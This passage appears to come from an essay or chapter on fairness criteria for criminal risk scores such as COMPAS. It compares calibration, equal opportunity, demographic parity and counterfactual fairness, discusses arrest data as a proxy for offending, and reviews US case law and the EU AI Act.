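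But a county can satisfy equal opportunity without helping anyone the criterion was meant to protect. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a wrong flag. Even at the lowest estimate, a county choosing between the two lotteries calculated earlier would leave every black defendant's flag in place and flag more white defendants.

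Demographic parity protects a racial group from bearing more than its share of punishment. Chouldechova calls it "a difficult criterion to motivate" for recidivism scores, and the argument for it rests mainly on distrust of the arrest records. If a court cannot tell how much of the 12-point gap in base rates comes from policing, equal flag rates at least keep the full gap from carrying over into its decisions. But the score would still rank people by those records, and a court that distrusts them that much has a better reason to stop using the score than to equalise its flag rates.

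Counterfactual fairness protects a person from being detained because of something their race caused. This is appealing when race has inflated the person's record, as when two of a defendant's five arrests would not have happened on a less heavily patrolled street. It is less appealing when race has affected conduct. If growing up in a segregated neighbourhood has made a defendant more likely to commit a violent crime, that is an injustice to the defendant, but a court that ignored the extra risk would expose other people to it, often people from the same neighbourhood.

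### The case for calibration alone

Some philosophers think a court needs none of these criteria. On their view it needs a calibrated score and a sensible threshold. Robert Long, in *Fairness in machine learning*, derives the threshold from the harm done by each kind of mistake. If correct decisions count as zero, the court should detain anyone whose risk exceeds

harm of a wrong detention / (harm of a wrong detention + harm of a wrong release).

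The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Applying that ratio to detention gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. If a wrong release is instead 2.6 times as bad as a wrong detention, the threshold is 1/3.6, or 28%. In the data of Flores and colleagues, even the defendants whom COMPAS labelled low risk had rearrest rates of 29% and 35%, so a court with a 28% threshold would jail many of them. The 2.6 ratio is hard to accept for jail, though it might suit a decision about extra supervision.

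Calibration matters here because it makes a threshold correspond to the same risk in every group. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants but only 60% for black ones. A judge who detained everyone with an 8 would in effect hold black defendants to a stricter standard, whatever the groups' base rates. Long therefore considers calibration necessary for a fair procedure when mistakes do equal harm to everyone. He does not consider it sufficient, because a calibrated score can still be needlessly inaccurate or be used with a bad threshold.

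### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, supports this view with a thought experiment. Each person has a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no method could predict better, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

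Hedden then chooses coins for the rooms and assumes that they land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 10 / 20 = 50% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| Flag rate (heads predicted) | 12 / 20 = 60% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 / 10 = 30% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
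| False negative rate | 1 / 10 = 10% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 / 12 = 75% | 6 / 10 = 60% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups. Error rates differ between the rooms because the coins in room B are closer to the threshold, another case of infra-marginality. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness. Hedden allows that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness.

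Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a published reply to Hedden's coin example, written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. Anyone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. A defendant can't be released that often, so a recidivism score has to judge each person by what happened to other people who resembled them. The four researchers accept that Hedden's example is valid but argue that it leaves open whether the criteria are necessary for predictions based on similar people.

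Hedden partly anticipates this by describing a version in which an algorithm predicts recidivism from ordinary features and people are again randomly assigned to rooms. But Hedden assumes that the algorithm gives each individual's true probability of reoffending, which data about other people cannot guarantee. So the reply still weakens the inference from the coin example to COMPAS.

The random assignment is another reason for caution. If 40 people with these coins were split at random between two rooms of twenty, this exact arrangement would come up about once in 138 billion draws. In large rooms filled at random, the mix of coins would be almost the same and every criterion would nearly hold. People in Broward are not assigned to races at random, and the gaps there call for an explanation. Hedden only needs to show that an innocent explanation is possible, and the example does that, but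 it gives no reason to expect one.

Hedden's example satisfies counterfactual fairness, which is not among the eleven criteria. Moving someone to the other room would not change their coin, so it would not change their prediction. Hedden's argument therefore counts against demographic parity and equal opportunity as necessary conditions for fairness, but not against counterfactual fairness.

Calibration has critics too. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* compares risk scores with hiring, where people do not usually consider a lack of calibration unfair bias, and finds no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard. Hedden describes a case in which calibration is awkward. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everybody in room A and 0.3 for everybody in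 room B, which judge people purely by their room. Hedden would accept this rather than give up calibration, but many people would not if the rooms were races.

### Would you rather have been in the other group?

Long's main argument against equal false positive rates also uses an invented example. A teacher grades 30 papers from each of two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so a B is the right grade 80% of the time in both sections. But the false positive rate, the share of papers deserving an A that get a B, is 2 / 20 = 10% in section 1 and 4 / 10 = 40% in section 2.

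Filbert, who is in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that the grading was unfair to his section. According to Long, Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way. Long argues that if no one in a group has a reason to prefer being in the other group, the difference in rates gives none of them grounds to call the procedure unfair.

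In a variation, the teacher grades section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, 3 of them wrongly. Filbert now has a reason to be glad he is in section 2. But section 1's false positive rate is still only 15%, compared with 40% in section 2, so if he chose the section with the lower rate, he would choose section 1.

I find no gap in this reasoning as long as Filbert's paper stays the same when he changes section.

 

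A defendant whose neighbourhood the police patrol heavily might have had three arrests instead of five if they had been of another race, and so has a reason to prefer being in the other group. Long's test then comes close to counterfactual fairness, since both depend on how the same person would have fared in the other group. Long treats biased arrest records as a separate problem, a kind of miscalibration. Either way, the complaint is about the arrest record, not the false positive rate.

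Long also explains why equal false positive rates seem attractive. Suppose a caving trip has 120 places for 150 people who are all known to be short enough to fit. A fair lottery would give men and women the same 20% chance of exclusion. Equal opportunity requires similar equality among people who will not reoffend, but a court does not know who they are, so it cannot hold a lottery among them alone. It can equalise their chances across groups only by using different thresholds for people who look equally risky.

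### Unequal errors as a warning

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) defends a more modest role for error rates. She argues that equal predictive values concern what a judge should believe about a flagged person, whereas fairness is mostly about how to treat people. A jury would be unjust if it convicted white defendants only when it was sure beyond reasonable doubt, but convicted black defendants when guilt was more likely than not. One can describe this injustice as requiring different levels of confidence for the two groups, or as striking a different balance for each between convicting the innocent and freeing the guilty.

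Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In Broward, this ratio is 1.6 (44.8 / 28.0) for black defendants and 0.5 (23.5 / 47.7) for white defendants. COMPAS appears to give a missed reoffender more weight than a wrong flag when the defendant is black, and less weight when the defendant is white.

Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead. Blackstone's ratio applies to people with equally strong evidence against them, while a group's error rates also include everyone with stronger or weaker evidence against them. Hellman therefore sees unequal ratios as a reason to spend money on checking the data, and to hesitate even if the data are accurate, but does not think they amount to unfairness.

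The hesitation comes from what Hellman calls compounding injustice. Suppose that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison for that reason makes no factual mistake, but it uses a wrong done to them as a reason to impose further hardship. The same could be true of a score that counts leaving school early against people whose schools were bad because of their race.

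The ratios for PATTERN, the federal prison tool, are about 1.8 for Black men and 0.5 for white men, close to those for COMPAS. But PATTERN overstates the risk of Black men compared with white men who have the same score, while COMPAS was roughly calibrated. The warning was worth taking seriously for both tools, but readers could not tell from it whether a tool was calibrated.

Hellman also answers the argument that detaining risky black defendants benefits black communities, whose members are often the victims. Her analogy is an exam that wrongly fails many well-prepared men. Men who never took the exam face less competition for jobs, but this does not make it fair to the men who failed. This is a sound point about fairness between defendants, but a court also owes protection to potential victims, so it should consider their safety when choosing the threshold.

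### How well does arrest measure offending?

All the error rates and predictive values so far treat a new arrest as the outcome, but judges want to know about new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police caught the same share of offenders in every group, the gap between arrests and offending would distort comparisons between groups less.

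Researchers often treat violent arrests as the most trustworthy, because victims report violence and officers have less discretion about it. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Florida was not one of the states. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both recorded as black or white. These are the shares that led to an arrest:

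| Offence | Black offenders | White offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 67% | 73% |
| Rape | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 43% | 57% |

For robbery and assault, police were more likely to arrest white offenders than black offenders, so violent arrests would understate black offending relative to white offending. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were black. In the Nashville area, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates.

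Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating crimes against black victims, or that black residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. Their data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude unreported crimes and record most Hispanic people as white.

Drug offences are different because they rarely have a victim who calls the police, so officers find them mainly where they look. Fogliato and colleagues refer to ample evidence that minorities run a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) measures this with an enforcement ratio, which divides the share of black people's offences that police record by the share of white people's. If police recorded 6% of black people's offences and 2% of white people's, the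 ratio would be 3. The number of recorded offences would then be a poor way to compare how often a black person and a white person had offended.

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated what this does to risk scores. They calculated four scores for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Two came from the Public Safety Assessment (an American pretrial tool), one from a pretrial tool used in Virginia, and one from a British reconviction scale. Black people's scores were higher than those of white people of similar age, sex and arrest record by only 0.5 to 2.8% of each scale's range.

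They then tried to match people on offending instead:

1. They estimated the chance that an offence leads to arrest, by type of offence and by the offender's age, sex and race. For drugs and drink-driving they used a national survey in which people report their own offences, and for violence and property crime a national survey of victims.
2. They divided the number of arrests by these rates to estimate the number of offences. Ten arrests at an arrest rate of 5%, for example, imply 200 offences.
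3. They estimated how many of the unrecorded offences people in the Harris County records had committed, and distributed these among them according to their histories and demographics.
4. They compared the scores of Black and white people with similar estimated offending.

The gap grew to between 4.5% and 11.0% of the range. The tool looked almost neutral when comparing people with the same arrests, but it gave Black people noticeably higher scores than white people who had probably committed similar offences. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size, because Zilka and colleagues applied national arrest rates to one county and had to invent the individual histories.

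The two studies are compatible because Fogliato and colleagues examined only violent offences that police already knew about, while Zilka and colleagues included drug offences and drink-driving. Whether arrests overstate or understate black offending depends on the offence and the place, so no single correction would suit every score.

### How bad records change the verdicts

A calculation with ProPublica's counts shows how much depends on the direction of the bias. Suppose police missed a quarter of the reoffenders of one race and caught all those of the other. Suppose also that COMPAS had flagged the missed reoffenders as often as it flagged the caught ones of the same race. Moving the missed people from "not rearrested" to "reoffended" gives these rates, with the figure for black defendants first:

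| Assumption | Base rate | Flag rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests record all reoffending | 51%, 39% | 59%, 35% | 45%, 23% | 63%, 59% |
| Police missed a quarter of white reoffenders | 51%, 52% | 59%, 35% | 45%, 15% | 63%, 79% |
| Police missed a quarter of black reoffenders | 69%, 39% | 59%, 35% | 30%, 23% | 84%, 59% |

If police missed white reoffenders, Northpointe's defence would fail, because a flagged black defendant would be much less likely to reoffend than a flagged white one. The gap in false positive rates would also be 29 points instead of 21. If police missed black reoffenders, that gap would shrink to about 7 points, and flags would understate the risk of black defendants.

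The demographic parity gap is 24 points in every row because the test does not use the outcome. The argument for enforcing parity does change. In the second row the groups reoffend about equally often, so equal flag rates would sacrifice little and would be compatible with equalised odds. In the third row the base rates differ by 29 points, so parity would require the court to ignore a large difference in conduct.

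Counterfactual fairness does not use the outcome either, but it depends on the inputs, which police also produce. If police enforce drug laws heavily, a black defendant would have more prior arrests and a higher score. If they neglect assaults on black victims, the defendant's record could show fewer arrests, which would lower the score. An analyst would have to model both effects for each type of offence.

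Calibration within each race is therefore the best-supported minimum for a score that can lead to detention, but only if the outcome it predicts measures crime reasonably well. Hellman reports that the legal scholar Sandra Mayson would use only arrests for serious violent crime. That would avoid the worst distortions from drug policing, although the figures for robbery show that it would not remove all bias. Unequal error rates are then worth reporting as a reason to look for faults. Counterfactual reasoning is most useful earlier, when developers decide which inputs to leave out, because they can exclude minor drug arrests without a complete causal model.

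### When a flag brings help

The arguments change if flagged people get help instead of being jailed. Long imagines a court that gives cash to everyone at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would still have the higher false positive rate, but this would mean that more of them received money they did not strictly need. To equalise the rates, the court would have to set a higher threshold for black defendants and refuse some of them money that it gave to white defendants with the same risk.

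Suppose each flag in Broward brought a place on a job programme instead of detention. The lottery that equalised false positive rates by removing flags from black defendants would then take places from 1,037 of them, including 653 who would go on to be rearrested. Few people who supported the lottery when a flag led to detention would support it when a flag led to a job programme.

The people with the strongest claim to help are now those who would otherwise be rearrested, and they are harmed when their scores are too low. COMPAS would offer help to 72.0% of the black defendants in this group and 52.3% of the white defendants. Equal opportunity would therefore mean equal true positive rates, as it did in the four assistance programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied. The county could equalise the rates by offering places to more white defendants. Many of those places would go to people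 who did not need them, which would cost money but would not deprive anyone of their freedom.

Counterfactual fairness keeps the same formula but may lose its appeal. If heavy policing added two arrests to a black defendant's record, removing them would lower the defendant's score and might take away a place on the programme. Someone who sees the programme as partial compensation for unjust policing would want to leave the arrests in. The case for calibration changes least, because the people running a programme with limited places still need to know who is at risk.

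In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson proposes that courts respond to high risk with support wherever they can. Hellman agrees that this would make unequal errors less troubling but expects practical and political obstacles. Support can also be partly a penalty. A drug course benefits someone who wants it, but if missing a session can lead to jail, the arguments about wrongful detention apply again.

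How officials respond to a score can matter more than its statistics. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. In Broward, for example, the judge who handled most release hearings said he had stopped relying on the scores.

### Thresholds and race in American law

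American constitutional law makes most of the adjustments described so far hard to use. A government that classifies people by race must usually pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Hellman expects a court to apply this test to separate thresholds for black and white defendants and to find that they fail. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, has made such thresholds even less likely to pass.

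This obstacle affects all three criteria. Broward could not safely use race-specific thresholds or lotteries to achieve demographic parity or equal opportunity, nor could it safely use a counterfactually fair score such as X − 2A, which subtracts arrests from the records of one group only. The rule resembles fairness through unawareness with a single threshold for everyone.

Hellman thinks the law leaves more room to use race inside the model. Suppose unstable housing predicts rearrest for white defendants but not for black ones. A model could use race to decide whether to count housing, and then apply the same threshold to everyone's estimated risk. She argues that this might not count as disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of race, since the model would use only relevant information about each person. She cites as a partial precedent a district court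 ruling from 2000 that allowed the census to ask about race. Such a model would help with calibration, but Hellman's argument is from 2020, and a county that relied on it now would take a considerable legal risk.

A developer may still choose between race-neutral designs. According to Hellman, the Constitution forbids such a design only if the developer adopted it because it would affect the races unequally, and foreseeing that effect is not enough. So the Constitution does not require demographic parity, equal error rates or equal predictive values.

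### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The American legal rule closest to demographic parity is disparate impact. Under this rule, a practice can be unlawful because it burdens one group more, even if nobody intended it to. The institution can usually defend the practice by justifying it, which brings the rule closer to conditional demographic parity. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* stresses that the four-fifths ratio is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

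Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers courts and sheriff's offices that receive federal money. Justice Department regulations under Title VI used to prohibit practices with discriminatory effects. After *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, private individuals could not sue under those regulations, so enforcement depended on the federal government.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order required agencies to give such enforcement low priority and the attorney general to begin repealing the Title VI rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added to Title VII in 1991.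 Those provisions cover only employment, so they don't help a defendant with a COMPAS score.

### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on COMPAS, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerned due process and did not directly address racial fairness. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the appeal of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had mentioned his COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that this denied him due process because the formula was secret, the scores described groups and not him as an individual, and COMPAS took his sex into account.

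The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing the scores must include warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. They must also state that there is no validation study for Wisconsin's population and that the tool needs to be rechecked as populations change.

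These requirements are closest to calibration, and none of them corresponds to demographic parity, equal opportunity or counterfactual fairness. The court accepted the use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate, and the warning about validation concerns whether a score corresponds to the same risk in Wisconsin as elsewhere. The ruling binds only Wisconsin courts, and the United States Supreme Court declined to review it in 2017.

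### Crime prediction under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the basis of a prediction more than its error rates. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

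A score based only on age, neighbourhood and personality would probably fall under the ban. The Act classes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk if they don't rely solely on profiling, and these remain lawful under conditions. Their developers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, test for accuracy and allow for human oversight. The Act as adopted also lets developers process data on race when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which would help auditors who lack such data.

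The Act does not prescribe a fairness metric, so a developer could try to satisfy it with any of the criteria. The ban, which resembles none of them, reflects the older idea that the state should judge people by what they have done rather than by the kind of person they appear to be.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk obligations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as law enforcement. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the dates now in force.
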